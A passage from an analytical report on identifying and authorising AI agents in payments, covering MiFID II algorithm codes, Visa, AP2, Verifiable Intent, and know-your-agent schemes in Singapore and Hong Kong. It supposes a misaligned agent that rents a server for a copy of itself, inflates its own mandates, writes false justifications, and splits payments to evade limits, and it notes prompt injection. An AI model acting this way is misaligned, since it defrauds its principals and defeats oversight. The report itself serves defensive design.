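Securities markets already have a version of this. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment firms and trading venues, applies to firms whose software makes decisions such as whether and when to place an order, at what price and in what quantity. EU securities regulator ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) sets out this definition and the duties that follow from it, including notifying national regulators.

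The rules require identifiers in two sets of records. *Article 2 Identification of the relevant parties*, part of an EU regulation that Britain kept after Brexit, requires a trading venue to record, for every order, the member firm that submitted it, the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and the person or algorithm that handled its execution. If one program at a fund decides to buy 10,000 shares and another splits the purchase into small orders, the record contains a code for each program. The FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28* specifies a national identification number for a person and a code of up to 50 characters for an algorithm.

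Firms must also report their completed trades to regulators. The standard for those reports, *RTS 22* (2016), requires "unique, robust and consistent identifiers" for algorithms. It explains that regulators need to identify an algorithm that chooses where or how to trade because it can be responsible for market abuse.

Venues and regulators see the codes, but the rules do not require anyone to show them to the trader on the other side. Orders at the trading venue Equiduct carry short codes, and the venue keeps a list linking these to the full identifiers, according to its *Record Keeping Specification*. Austrian law requires an exchange to give the regulator such information on request, as shown in JUSLINE's *§ 11 Börsegesetz Algorithmischer Handel*. The equivalent in a payment would be an identifier that the bank and the authorities could see but the shop could not.

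The codes identify an algorithm, not a running copy of it, so they resemble the system half of the format in *IDs for AI Systems*. Germany introduced a similar rule before MiFID II took effect. *Algo flagging*, guidance from the German derivatives exchange Eurex, explains that one code covers the whole sequence of instructions that shapes an order without human intervention. If a change to the instructions alters the algorithm's behaviour, it needs a new code. Parsons's *Algo flagging looms large in Germany* says that an order also had to refer to every other algorithm involved in it, a requirement close to the proposed links between parent and child agents.

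Those links caused difficulties even among professional traders. Markets Media's *German regulator warns algo tagging* cites Christian Voigt of the trading software company Fidessa, who said that problems arose when several algorithms were behind one order, for example when a client asked a broker to run an algorithm on its behalf. The office agent that hands its task to another company's agent would raise the same question of who must report what. In April 2026 the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, also told firms that it expected them to define consistently what counts as a trading algorithm and when one has materially changed. Such definitions will be harder to write for AI agents, whose behaviour can change with every document they read.

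Rules that require the codes are much easier to find than evidence that supervisors have used them. When the German rule was new, FinTech Futures' *Algo tagging* asked what the regulator and the exchanges would do with the data, and little published since then answers that question. To measure algorithmic trading for its review, ESMA asked 52 venues for aggregate figures for 2018 and 2019, which put high-frequency trading at about 60% of share trading by volume. It also counted notifications from firms, including 246 to their home regulators. The venues may have used the codes to produce their totals, but ESMA does not say that they did. The AFM based a review of firms' controls on the firms' self-assessments and on detailed examinations of several firms and venues.

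This is only weak evidence that the codes are useless. Both exercises were general surveys, and a code is more likely to help someone investigating a particular suspicious order. Supervisors also have good reason not to publicise how they catch people. At least one exchange, the Tradegate Berlin Stock Exchange, requires members to give each algorithm a permanent identifier and test it before its first use, according to its *Registrierung Test Algorithmen*.

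Europe's rules on algorithmic trading show the risk of a broad definition. *Don't be fooled by statistics*, a blog post on the financial technology site Finextra, argues that MiFID II's definition covers traders who use something as simple as an automatic stop order, so almost every order counts as algorithmic. If payment rules defined agents as loosely, subscription renewals would carry the same label as the office agent's purchases, and a bank would learn very little from the label.

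MiFID II also relies on regulators knowing who the trading firms are and being able to punish them, since a firm assigns its own codes and could lie about them. Payments lack this accountability. The office agent could belong to any of the millions of people and companies with a bank account, and a bank can't count on all of them to label their agents honestly. This is why the proposals for payments depend so heavily on deployers and signatures.

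## Mandates: signed proof of what an agent may buy

An identifier can show the firm's bank that officebuyer-3 made a payment, but not whether the firm wanted the toner. A *mandate*, the principal's signed authorisation, might list the toner, name the shop and set a limit of $250.

At checkout, a shop might want to know whether the buyer is an agent, which agent it is, and whether its principal authorised the purchase. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The shop could confirm that a well-known deployer runs the agent and still not know whether the firm it is buying for wanted forty boxes of toner. It could also confirm the firm's approval without knowing which agent presented it.

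Payment companies have worked mostly on authorisation, because customers who dispute a charge usually argue that they never agreed to it. The main exception is Visa, whose protocol for shops starts with recognising the agent.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's product chief, Forestell (2025), writes in *From bot to buyer* that shops have spent decades tuning their fraud systems to catch visitors that don't behave like people. Those systems now block agents that real customers have sent. Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops tell these agents from hostile bots. It developed the protocol with Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites.

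Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how the check works. A developer registers its agent with Visa, which publishes the agent's public key in a directory. Whenever the agent requests a page from a shop, its software adds a signature to the request. The signature covers:

- the shop's web address and the page
- the times between which the signature is valid (an hour apart in Cloudflare's example)
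- a code that the agent may use only once
- a tag that shows whether the agent has come to browse or to pay.

Cloudflare looks up the key, checks the time, the code and the tag, and verifies the signature. A thief who copied the request couldn't resend it, because Cloudflare would recognise the code, or use it at another shop, because the address would be wrong. Shops can also run the check themselves, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains.

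The agent can also pass on details about the customer, such as an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to a card the shop has on file. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) presents all this as a way for shops to verify that the agent has the user's permission. But according to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, the agent signs the customer and payment details with the same key it uses for the web request. The signature therefore proves only that a registered agent claims to have permission, because the customer hasn't signed anything that the shop can check. Lohe and Allen also describe authenticating each agent *developer*, so the signature may not distinguish the office agent from thousands of other copies of the same product.

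Visa collects the customer's approval on a separate platform, Visa Intelligent Commerce. The customer confirms the instruction to the agent with a *passkey*, a secret key that a phone or computer uses only after its owner unlocks the device, for instance with a fingerprint. Visa also uses the platform to give the agent payment credentials for each purchase. Visa says that companies joining the platform must also adopt the Trusted Agent Protocol.

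### Card numbers for agents

The credentials Visa supplies are *tokenised*. A payment token is a substitute card number and is unrelated to stablecoins. The shop charges the substitute, and the card network replaces it with the real number before the issuer sees the transaction. A network can restrict a token to one device, one shop or one agent, so a thief gains little by stealing it.

Visa's platform creates tokens specific to an agent, so the issuer can cancel the office agent's token without cancelling the company card. The issuer can also tell from the token that an agent made the payment, if the network marks the token as an agent's. Without that mark, the issuer cannot tell from the token whether an agent paid, because tokens are already common. Forestell reports that more than half of Visa's online sales by value used them in December 2025.

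Visa promises issuers "full visibility and control" and reports that European banks have completed live purchases by agents. Mastercard similarly promised better visibility when it launched Agent Pay, which also uses tokens. Mastercard requires agents to register before they can pay, and Agent Pay relies on the same kind of signed web request as Visa's protocol. Both promises concern participating issuers, and the token covers only payments the agent makes with it.

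### AP2 and Verifiable Intent

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A *payment mandate* covers how much it may pay, to whom and from which card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Because the two are separate, the payment companies don't receive the list of items. Accounts of the earlier version use other names, such as "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

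Each kind can be open or closed. An *open* mandate sets limits, such as "toner from this shop, up to $250", before there is a particular order. A *closed* mandate approves one finished order. If the principal is present, they look at the order and sign the closed mandates themselves. If not, they sign open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs closed ones that must stay within those limits.

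AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker because it considers prompt injection infeasible to prevent. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The principal therefore has to approve mandates on a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved. Otherwise a compromised agent could show the principal one order and submit another. AP2 leaves it to other protocols to identify the agent, so a shop can receive good proof that the principal approved an order without knowing anything about the agent that submitted it.

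The firm may not have made the signature itself, because AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, a bank or other issuer gives the principal a digital credential, and the principal's device signs with the credential's key. In the other, the deployer collects the principal's approval in its own app and signs on their behalf. Shops and payment companies then have to trust each deployer to ask for approval properly and to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach.

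Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and published it in March 2026. It has also gone to FIDO. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the standard for how people define and communicate their consent, and Verifiable Intent as the standard for how others verify it. The two overlap a good deal. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, sets out three layers of signatures:

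| Layer | Signer | Content | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company that provides the card credential | The cardholder's email address, the card's last four digits, the public key of the cardholder's device | About a year |
| 2 | The cardholder's device | Either a finished order, or spending limits and the agent's public key | About 15 minutes for an order; 1 to 30 days for limits |
| 3, only if the agent acts alone | The agent | The final payment, for the card network; the final order, for the shop | About 5 minutes |

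Each layer contains the public key that verifies the next, so the network can trace the agent's payment back to a cardholder. Software enforces the limits on amount, payee and shop. Product name, brand, colour and size are only informational, so an agent that bought the wrong brand of toner could pass these checks unless the cardholder had listed the exact products allowed. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents the result as a record that customers, shops and issuers can all use in a dispute.

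Ant International, the Singapore company behind the Alipay+ network of mobile wallets, has its own Agentic Mobile Protocol and has joined Visa and Mastercard in a framework for know-your-agent checks. A wallet company that holds a customer's balance and runs the app where the customer approves payments could collect the mandate, check it and release the money itself. It would then be well placed to recognise the agent's payments, unlike a bank that had only topped up the wallet.

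### The $240 purchase under AP2

Suppose the office manager wants the agent to restock while everyone is at lunch. The firm pays by card, and its wallet app acts as both the trusted surface and the *credential provider*, AP2's name for the company that supplies the means of payment.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable kinds of paper and toner, the quantities and the shop. The payment mandate names the shop and the company card, sets a maximum of $250 and expires that evening.
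2. The wallet app shows both drafts to the manager, who approves them with a fingerprint. The app signs them and returns them to the agent. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. The payment mandate also contains a *hash* of the checkout mandate, a short string computed from its contents that would change if anyone edited them.
3. The manager leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a statement of the final order, including the prices and the $240 total.
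4. The agent creates a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both include the hash of the shop's statement, and the agent signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet company. The company checks the signatures, the shop, the card and the amount. It then issues a payment token for this order, perhaps after showing the mandate to the card network.
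6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the hash matches its own order and that every item fits the manager's list, then passes the token to its payment processor.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order and sends the transaction through the network to the issuer. The shop or its processor may add a signal that an agent took part. The issuer can approve the payment, decline it or ask the manager for further verification.
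8. The processor and the shop issue signed receipts, which the firm could later combine with the mandates in a dispute.

If the agent adds a month's server rental to the basket, the shop should reject the order, because AP2's rule on items requires the basket to match the list exactly. But only the shop checks this. The wallet company and the processor see the amount and the payee, not the items. A careless or dishonest shop could ignore the mismatch, though it might lose a later dispute. The $250 limit is more reliable because companies that don't profit directly from the sale also check it.

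Repeated purchases are harder to control. AP2 forbids an agent from using one open mandate for a second order unless it has received a rejection for the first, but the agent's own software has to enforce this rule. Wallet companies, networks and processors may refuse overlapping orders but don't have to. The documentation suggests that ordinary code, not the language model, should control the agent's signing key and inspect each closed mandate before signing it. APort Vault (2026) evaluates an authorisation check that also runs outside the model.

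A firm that wants the agent to buy supplies all month could sign a reusable payment mandate with a total budget of $500 and an expiry date 30 days away. The companies that verify the mandate would then have to add up the agent's earlier payments. A mandate works only with one agent's key, so if the agent created ten sub-agents, as in the earlier case, they couldn't each claim $500. The current version doesn't define how an agent could pass part of its mandate to another agent.

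The specification still has inconsistencies. For example, it defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets the maximum at 100.50. A developer who copied that example could set a limit a hundred times too low, or a hundred times too high if they tried to correct it and converted the wrong way.

### Paying without a mandate

An x402 payment needs only one signature, which the agent makes with its wallet's key to approve the transfer. The protocol requires no evidence that a principal approved the purchase. If a firm has put $500 in the wallet, that balance may be the only limit on the agent's spending.

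Developers can combine the two approaches. AP2's documentation links to a sample in which an agent pays over x402 while its user is absent. But a seller that only wants to be paid 14 cents for a page of data has little reason to demand a mandate, and checking one might take more effort than the sale is worth.

| | Signed content | Signer | Recipient | Whether the card issuer learns that an agent acted |
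|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visa Trusted Agent Protocol** | The web request and its purpose; customer and payment details | The agent | The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf | Not from the signature; possibly from an agent-specific token |
| **Verifiable Intent** | The cardholder's credential; the limits or the finished order; the agent's final order and payment | The credential provider, the cardholder and, if it acts alone, the agent | The network for the payment, the shop for the order | Yes, if the agent acted alone and the network passes on the evidence |
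| **AP2** | The limits or the finished order; the shop's statement of the order | The principal or the deployer, the shop and, if it acts alone, the agent | The shop for the order; the credential provider, network and processor for the payment | Only if another company shares the mandate or adds the optional signal |
| **x402** | A transfer of stablecoins | Whoever holds the wallet's key | The seller and often a facilitator | A stablecoin payment has no card issuer |

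None of the four includes a step that informs a regulator. A regulator that wanted to know what agents had bought would have to ask the companies for their records, and might not find many. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep mandates or how to retrieve them. A bank that holds a payment mandate also has no standard way to request the matching checkout mandate, although the shared hash would make it easy to recognise.

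When the buyer is a company, the wallet app can show that the office manager approved the toner, but not that the company had authorised the manager to spend its money. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, has proposed mandate credentials that would connect an agent to the organisation behind it.

### The Operator egg purchase

Mandates seem designed to prevent mistakes such as the $31 egg order that OpenAI's Operator agent placed for a journalist without asking, but some mandates would have allowed that order.

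The most reliable protection would have been a closed checkout mandate that the journalist had to sign. The trusted surface would have shown the order and the $31 total, and the purchase would have stopped there without the journalist's approval. OpenAI had intended Operator to stop and ask for approval in much the same way, but that safeguard was part of the system that made the mistake. Under AP2, the shop and the payment companies would have waited for a signature.

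An open payment mandate with a $20 limit would also have blocked the purchase, because the credential provider would have refused to issue a token for $31. A $40 limit would have allowed it. A checkout mandate that listed only "one dozen eggs" might not have blocked it either, since Operator did buy a dozen eggs. The shop would have noticed a problem only if it treated the order's $3 priority fee and $3 tip as extra items. A person who asks for eggs may not remember to set a limit on delivery charges.

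Visa's signed web request wouldn't have stopped the purchase by itself, because a registered agent that arrived to pay would have passed the check whether or not the journalist wanted to buy anything. The customer's passkey approval on Visa's separate platform could have stopped it, for the same reason as the closed mandate.

Mandates limit what an agent can buy only if the shop or the payment companies refuse agents that have no mandate. AP2 provides an error message for shops that don't support mandates, and the agent may take that message as a cue to use an ordinary checkout instead. If the agent can use a card saved in the customer's shop account, it can then complete the order as if it were the customer, and a $20 limit in the mandate wouldn't stop it from spending more.

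### Authority and goals

A valid mandate shows that someone allowed a purchase, but not why the agent made it. Suppose the firm also lets its agent spend $300 a month with a cloud company to keep the firm's website running. A misaligned agent could spend $50 of this on a server for a copy of itself. The seller would be on the list, the amount would be within the limit and every signature would be genuine, so the wallet company, the network and the issuer would all be right to conclude that the firm had authorised the payment.

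According to AP2's documentation, limits strictly bound the damage from a manipulated agent, even if the agent makes bad choices. This is mostly true for money that moves through the protocol, though it depends on companies preventing an agent from reusing a mandate. But the limits bound only financial damage, and if the agent's copy survives on the rented server, that is a more serious problem than the firm's $50 loss.

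The agent also helps to write its own limits. In AP2, the agent works out what the principal wants and drafts the mandate, which the trusted surface then displays accurately. The principal still has to notice if the draft is too generous. A misaligned agent could ask for a $2,000 budget and twenty sellers when it needed $250 and one seller, and a manager who approves several such requests a day might not object. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry date that lets the agent finish its task, but nobody checks whether the other limits are wider than necessary.

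Refused purchases could be more revealing than approved ones. If the office agent kept trying to buy computing time with a mandate for toner, the wallet company would have a record of each attempt. A careful misaligned agent would avoid this, since it knows the mandate's limits, but a clumsy one might not. AP2 requires the company that refuses a payment to send the agent a signed receipt explaining the error, but does not require it to tell the principal.

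## Know-your-agent requirements

The checks on a mandate confirm only that certain keys signed it. Know your agent (KYA) covers deciding whose keys to accept and what to do about an agent that later behaves badly.

People use "know your agent" (KYA) to mean several things. It has three meanings in a single International Monetary Fund note by Davidovic and Tourpe. In the note's table of technologies, KYA means identifying and authenticating software agents. In its description of Visa and Mastercard's products, KYA means the registration, signatures and tokens that help distinguish legitimate agents from malicious bots. In its advice to regulators, KYA means giving "financial bots" verifiable identities linked to legal entities. A bank could meet the first two descriptions without learning which company was responsible for the agent.

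### Four checks under one name

This table separates four checks. The proposals leave many practical details open, so parts of the table show the most natural arrangement rather than an agreed one.

| Check | Who would do it | When | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator:** which person or company answers for the agent? | The card network, wallet company or bank that admits the agent | Before the first payment, and again if the operator changes | The agent is not admitted, or all the operator's agents are suspended |
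| **Software:** is this the program it claims to be, and does it work safely? | The network or a testing company | Before admission and after significant updates | The deployer fixes the fault and applies again |
| **Authority:** did the principal allow this payment? | The wallet company, issuer or shop | At every payment | The payment is refused, or a person has to approve it |
| **Conduct:** is the agent behaving as expected? | The bank, wallet company or network | Continuously | A person investigates, and the agent may lose its access |

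An agent can pass some of these checks and fail others. If an attacker takes over the office agent through prompt injection, its operator is still a respectable company and its software is still the version that passed the tests. The payment may even fit the mandate if the attacker orders toner for a different address. By contrast, an agent written by a student might have an unknown operator and untested software but buy exactly what the student wanted.

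The misaligned office agent from the previous section, which spent $50 of the firm's website budget on a server for a copy of itself, would pass the operator and authority checks. A software test might have revealed this tendency beforehand, if the agent behaved in the test as it did later. Otherwise, the problem could be detected only by monitoring the agent's conduct. The operator check would then be useful because the bank would know whom to call.

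### How KYA differs from KYC

A bank that neglects its KYC duties risks a fine or a more severe penalty. US rules, for example, require a bank to obtain a new customer's name, address, identification number and, for individuals, date of birth. KYA has no comparable list of required information. Every proposal described below is a study, a voluntary framework, a trial or an announcement.

An agent is also harder to identify than a company. The firm that buys the toner has one registration number and will probably still have it in five years. Its agent may run as twenty instances this afternoon and on a different model next month. A bank can review a low-risk customer's file every few years, but a test of an agent's software could be out of date within weeks.

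Unlike a customer, an agent also can't pay a penalty or be taken to court, so KYA has to trace it to a person or company, which is where KYC starts. The firm's bank already has a KYC file on the firm and only needs to link the office agent to it. But the bank may know nothing about the deployer, and a card network that has vetted the deployer may know nothing about the firm. Identifying either one could satisfy a rule that each agent needs "an operator", even though a network needs to identify the deployer to deal with a faulty product, and a bank needs to identify the firm to check whether it really wanted a server.

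Davidovic and Tourpe raise a further legal difficulty. Most payment regimes require a payment order to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or the holder's legally recognised agent. "Agent" here means someone like an employee or a broker, and the rules were written before software could decide when to pay. Identifying the software precisely doesn't turn its decision into an instruction from the account holder. They suggest that the law will need a broader idea of authorisation, based on mandates with clear limits and on records that others can audit.

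They advise shifting from know your customer (KYC) to know your agent (KYA), an idea they credit to the World Economic Forum, but KYA makes more sense as an addition to KYC. Replacing KYC would be a mistake because it connects the office agent's card to a real firm. Without it, a bank could identify the program but would have nobody to hold responsible.

### The IMF note's three layers

In the note, published in April 2026, Davidovic and Tourpe also propose separating the agent's reasoning from the part of the system that moves money. Their reason is that a language model may respond differently to the same request, whereas a payment system has to apply the same rules each time and often can't reverse a completed payment.

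In the office purchase, the agent operates in the *intent layer*. It interprets the request to restock, compares shops and produces a structured instruction to pay one of them $240. The *control layer* then applies fixed rules to confirm the agent's identity, compare the payment with the mandate and the spending limits, and screen the parties against sanctions lists. If the instruction passes, the *settlement layer* moves the money without changing or reinterpreting the instruction. If it fails, the control layer rejects it or returns it to the agent for revision.

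Know-your-agent (KYA) checks belong in the control layer, together with the check on authority. No language model interprets the rules there, so an agent can't persuade the system to ignore them. But returning a failed instruction shows the agent where the limits are. An office agent whose $600 payment is rejected can try two payments of $300, and simple rules would approve both unless one of them limited the total. For that reason, it would be worth counting revised instructions.

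The layers are also less separate than the diagram suggests. Card companies have used neural networks to score payments for fraud since the 1990s, as the note recounts, and a bad score can stop a payment. The note argues that such systems may inform the controls but should not make the decision. In practice this might mean a fixed rule that declines any payment with a score above 90. That rule is predictable, but it relies on a score that isn't always predictable. Fraud models trained on human shoppers may also misjudge agents, and the note warns that methods based on human behaviour become ineffective when agents start the transactions.

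The note recommends human approval for high-risk or high-value payments, real-time monitoring for unusual behaviour, and supervised trials before a full launch. It acknowledges that waiting for approval can delay payments that other parties depend on. The recommendations have no official force, and the note does not represent the IMF's views. It presents the three layers as a framework for analysis and says that adoption is too limited to justify prescriptive policy.

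### Singapore's checkpoint for each action

Singapore has produced a more detailed design. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with a group of financial institutions and technology companies. SAFR places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes at runtime, meaning while it is working, and the execution of that decision. According to Fintech News Singapore, it is meant for actions such as starting payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications.

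Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes the framework's four components. They work on a shared record called the *governance envelope*, which sets out what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. SAFR is for financial institutions that deploy agents, so suppose the firm's bank supplies the office agent as a service.

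1. The agent proposes to pay the shop $240. Its envelope gives the reason as low stocks of toner and attaches the order.
2. The *agent identity* component matches the proposal to a registered agent. Nothing else happens until this succeeds.
3. The *controls repository*, the bank's rulebook, supplies the rules that apply. These can come from the law, the bank's own policies, the terms of the product or the firm's mandate.
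4. The *disposition engine* compares the proposal with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. A routine toner order would probably go through automatically.
5. The *audit log* records the decision in a form that lets people add entries but not quietly change old ones.

Treblle, a company that sells software for managing the interfaces between programs, lists five factors for the disposition engine: whether the action can be reversed, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is new or unusual. The last factor matters most for the misaligned office agent. A $50 server is cheap, harms no customer in any obvious way and breaks no limit, but it might be the first server the agent has rented from that seller. Treblle has a commercial interest in saying that an institution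 can't recognise unusual behaviour without a record of normal behaviour, but it is correct.

The agent supplies the envelope's reason for its own action, so a misaligned agent could falsely write that the website needs more capacity. The other components only partly fix this weakness. The bank could check the claim against evidence such as the site's traffic, but doing so for every $50 payment would cost more than most of the payments were worth. A false reason on file would still later help an investigator distinguish a mistake from concealment.

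SAFR covers an agent's authority and conduct better than its operator's identity, which makes sense for a bank's own agents because the bank is the operator. But the bank also writes the rules, runs the checkpoint and keeps the log, so an outsider would have to trust the bank to be honest. An agent that reaches the bank from elsewhere, for instance by using a customer's password, never passes through the checkpoint.

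According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS reports that companies have already applied the SAFR framework to routine payments and treasury operations within set mandates. A bank in Singapore can ignore the framework without breaking any rule. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not indicate what future guidance will contain.

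### The framework from Ant, Mastercard and Visa

On 10 September 2026 Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced that they had begun working on a shared KYA framework. Their starting point is SAFR, and they will develop the framework in Singapore through BuildFin.ai, the MAS industry platform that produced SAFR. The companies' joint release, Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), lists three parts of the framework.

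*Cross-network operator traceability* would link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder, business or other organisation. *Shared certification requirements* would assess each agent against security and behavioural standards. *Continuous transaction monitoring* would combine data on the agent's identity and payments, and feed the results back into its certification. These three parts correspond to the operator, software and conduct checks, respectively. Authority is not a separate part, presumably because each company already has a protocol for it.

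The most promising idea in the release is to feed monitoring results back into certification. Suppose officebuyer-3 passes its tests in March, then in June begins renting servers for hundreds of customers who asked for stationery. One bank might see only a single odd payment, but if payments identified the agent product, a network could see the pattern across many banks and withdraw the certificate. Ant could then warn Visa and Mastercard, which might not have seen anything wrong yet.

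It is unclear how far the companies would share such findings. Jiang-Ming Yang, Ant International's chief innovation officer, told CNBC that an agent registered with Ant would not need to register again with Visa or Mastercard, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. But the joint release says that each network will keep its own verification and decision-making. Both statements can be true if the networks accept the same paperwork and then make separate decisions. In that case, Visa might reject an agent that Ant had admitted, and an agent that was removed from one network could keep using another.

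The announcement contains no specifications or timetable. It doesn't say which tests an agent must pass, who will run them, how a deployer could appeal, or how quickly a network must act on a bad result. The wording is also cautious, with the companies saying they will "explore opportunities to work towards common principles". A sceptic could reasonably treat it as a statement of intent from three firms that want agents to use their networks.

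The plan could still work despite the lack of detail in September. The companies don't need a new law, because they can write requirements into the contracts that banks, shops and agent platforms already sign with them. Card networks have imposed detailed security standards on shops this way for about two decades. The companies also have working protocols to build on, and Mastercard and Visa already register agents. But until the companies publish the requirements, nobody can tell whether certification will be demanding or a formality.

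### Hong Kong's trials

Hong Kong is closer to testing a version of KYA with regulators overseeing the test. On 27 August 2026, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) and three other regulators chose 36 projects from nearly 100 proposals for the first group in their GenA.I. Sandbox++, a supervised setting where firms can try out AI systems. The projects involve 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners. Technical trials were due to begin later in the year, according to HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*.

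The project most relevant to KYA belongs to HKT Payment, the financial arm of the telecoms company HKT. *HKT to participate in GenA.I. Sandbox++ to develop AI Agent identity verification* (2026), HKT's own release on Media OutReach Newswire, describes an "Agentic ID" that would bind each agent to a verified person or business. HKT is building it with Red Date Technology and wants it to cover payments, wallet top-ups, transfers between people and transactions between institutions.

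The design uses three technologies. A *decentralised identifier* is an identifier that its holder controls with a private key, without depending on one central issuer. A *verifiable credential* is a signed statement about the holder, such as a bank's confirmation that it has checked a company's papers. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Together, these could let the office agent prove to a wallet company that it acts for a verified Hong Kong business without handing over the firm's registration documents.

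That would be a good way to identify who is behind an agent, and HKT also hopes it would reduce impersonation and unauthorised actions. It would reveal much less about the agent itself. A verified firm can run a badly designed agent, and the binding would not change if the agent began to misbehave. HKT does expect a clearer audit trail, which would help after something had gone wrong.

MPFA's *List of selected participants for the first cohort of the GenA.I. Sandbox++* (2026) gives "agentic payment" as an example of customer experience, not of risk management or fraud. The participants include Octopus Cards and WeChat Pay Hong Kong, with Visa's Hong Kong business as a technology partner. If they test payments by agents, the trials might at least show how often different companies' systems recognise the same agent.

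In November the HKMA widened the work by launching Project SAGE (Securing Agentic Finance with Governance and Enablement). The project will study how a firm can confirm which agent is acting and what it may do, and whether systems from different suppliers can exchange that information. It will look at shopping, corporate purchasing and payments between machines. According to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026), the HKMA presented these as areas for study, not as live services. The HKMA also published a discussion paper on how banks should oversee their use of agents and invited comments. Lai's *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the industry welcomed the paper, though smaller banks could find it hard to meet expectations about managing AI models.

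Hong Kong has no KYA law, but its banks are still responsible for how they use AI. The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) reports that Raymond Chan, the HKMA's head of enforcement and anti-money-laundering work, told a conference that the authority would never accept a bank blaming a machine for a failure in its internal controls. A bank that expects to be held responsible for its own agents has a reason to check them before any rule requires it. It has less reason to check a customer's agent, since it didn't choose that agent and can blame the customer.

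The proposals compare as follows, with existing KYC rules for reference.

| | Status | Operator | Software | Authority | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KYC** | Law | Account holder only | No | No check for agents | The account's activity, not the agent's |
| **IMF note**, April 2026 | Staff analysis without official force | Link to a legal entity | Authentication | Yes | Yes |
| **SAFR**, July 2026 | Voluntary industry framework, published with the regulator | Through the agent's registration | Confirms that the agent is registered | Yes | Yes, for each proposed action |
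| **HKT's Agentic ID**, August 2026 | Pilot | Verified person or business | No behavioural test described | An aim of the project | Audit trail |
| **Ant, Mastercard and Visa**, September 2026 | Announcement | Yes | Certification | Left to each company's protocol | Yes |
| **Project SAGE**, November 2026 | Official study | Under study | Under study | Under study | Under study |

### The person behind the agent

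KYA could produce an accurate description of the agent and still leave doubt about who is instructing it. If a thief gets into the office manager's account with the deployer, the agent's operator, software and registration all stay the same. Companies that sell identity checks for people often raise this objection. They would profit if payment firms accepted it, so the size of the gap should be examined closely.

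The gap is fairly narrow for a card or a bank transfer because the bank has already verified the account holder. It still has to confirm that the account holder, or someone with permission, gave this instruction. For important purchases, a fingerprint check on the manager's phone, like those used for mandates, confirms this reasonably well. It doesn't work when the agent acts for weeks on an old approval, because the thief may have gained access since then.

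The gap is much wider for stablecoins. A wallet may have no verified owner, and a check on the agent would then confirm the program's identity without showing whom it works for. The vendors have a point here, and HKT's plan to bind each agent to a verified principal addresses the problem for the agents that take part. Demanding proof of a live human at every payment would go too far, because it would defeat the purpose of having an agent that can restock an office while everyone is at lunch.

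### Rules before the practice

Another worry is that regulators will write rules for commerce that hardly exists yet. Agents make a tiny share of card payments, and nobody knows which protocols will survive. If a rule written in early 2026 had required each agent to have one operator and one fixed software version, it might already fit badly, because agents now start other agents and deployers replace models every few months. Small deployers would also have to pay for certification before they had much revenue, while the largest companies could easily afford it.

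But waiting also makes these requirements harder to introduce. Reserving a field for an agent's operator in a new payment message is easier than adding one after thousands of banks and shops have installed the system. If undisclosed agents become normal first, people will build businesses that depend on them and will resist any later requirement.

Some of the four checks are likely to become obsolete sooner than others. A requirement to verify the operator will probably remain useful, because banks will still want to know which person or company is responsible for an agent, however agents have changed by 2028. Software standards are the most likely to become obsolete, because they depend on how agents work and fail. This favours starting with operator verification and limiting behavioural tests to pilots for now. A verification requirement would also give regulators a rule they could enforce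 against a company that lied.

### When certificates attract the wrong applicants

Certified agents could be less trustworthy, on average, than uncertified ones. This happened with website privacy seals. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites that displayed a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with sites that didn't. He used data from automated tests for problems such as spyware and spam. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

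The seal attracted dubious sites rather than making sites worse. Dubious sites had more to gain from displaying it than well-known shops, which customers already trusted. TRUSTe's checks were too lax to keep such sites out, and it earned its money from the companies it certified. A competing scheme, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that its certificates were a better guide to which sites were trustworthy. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised, and the company settled the case.

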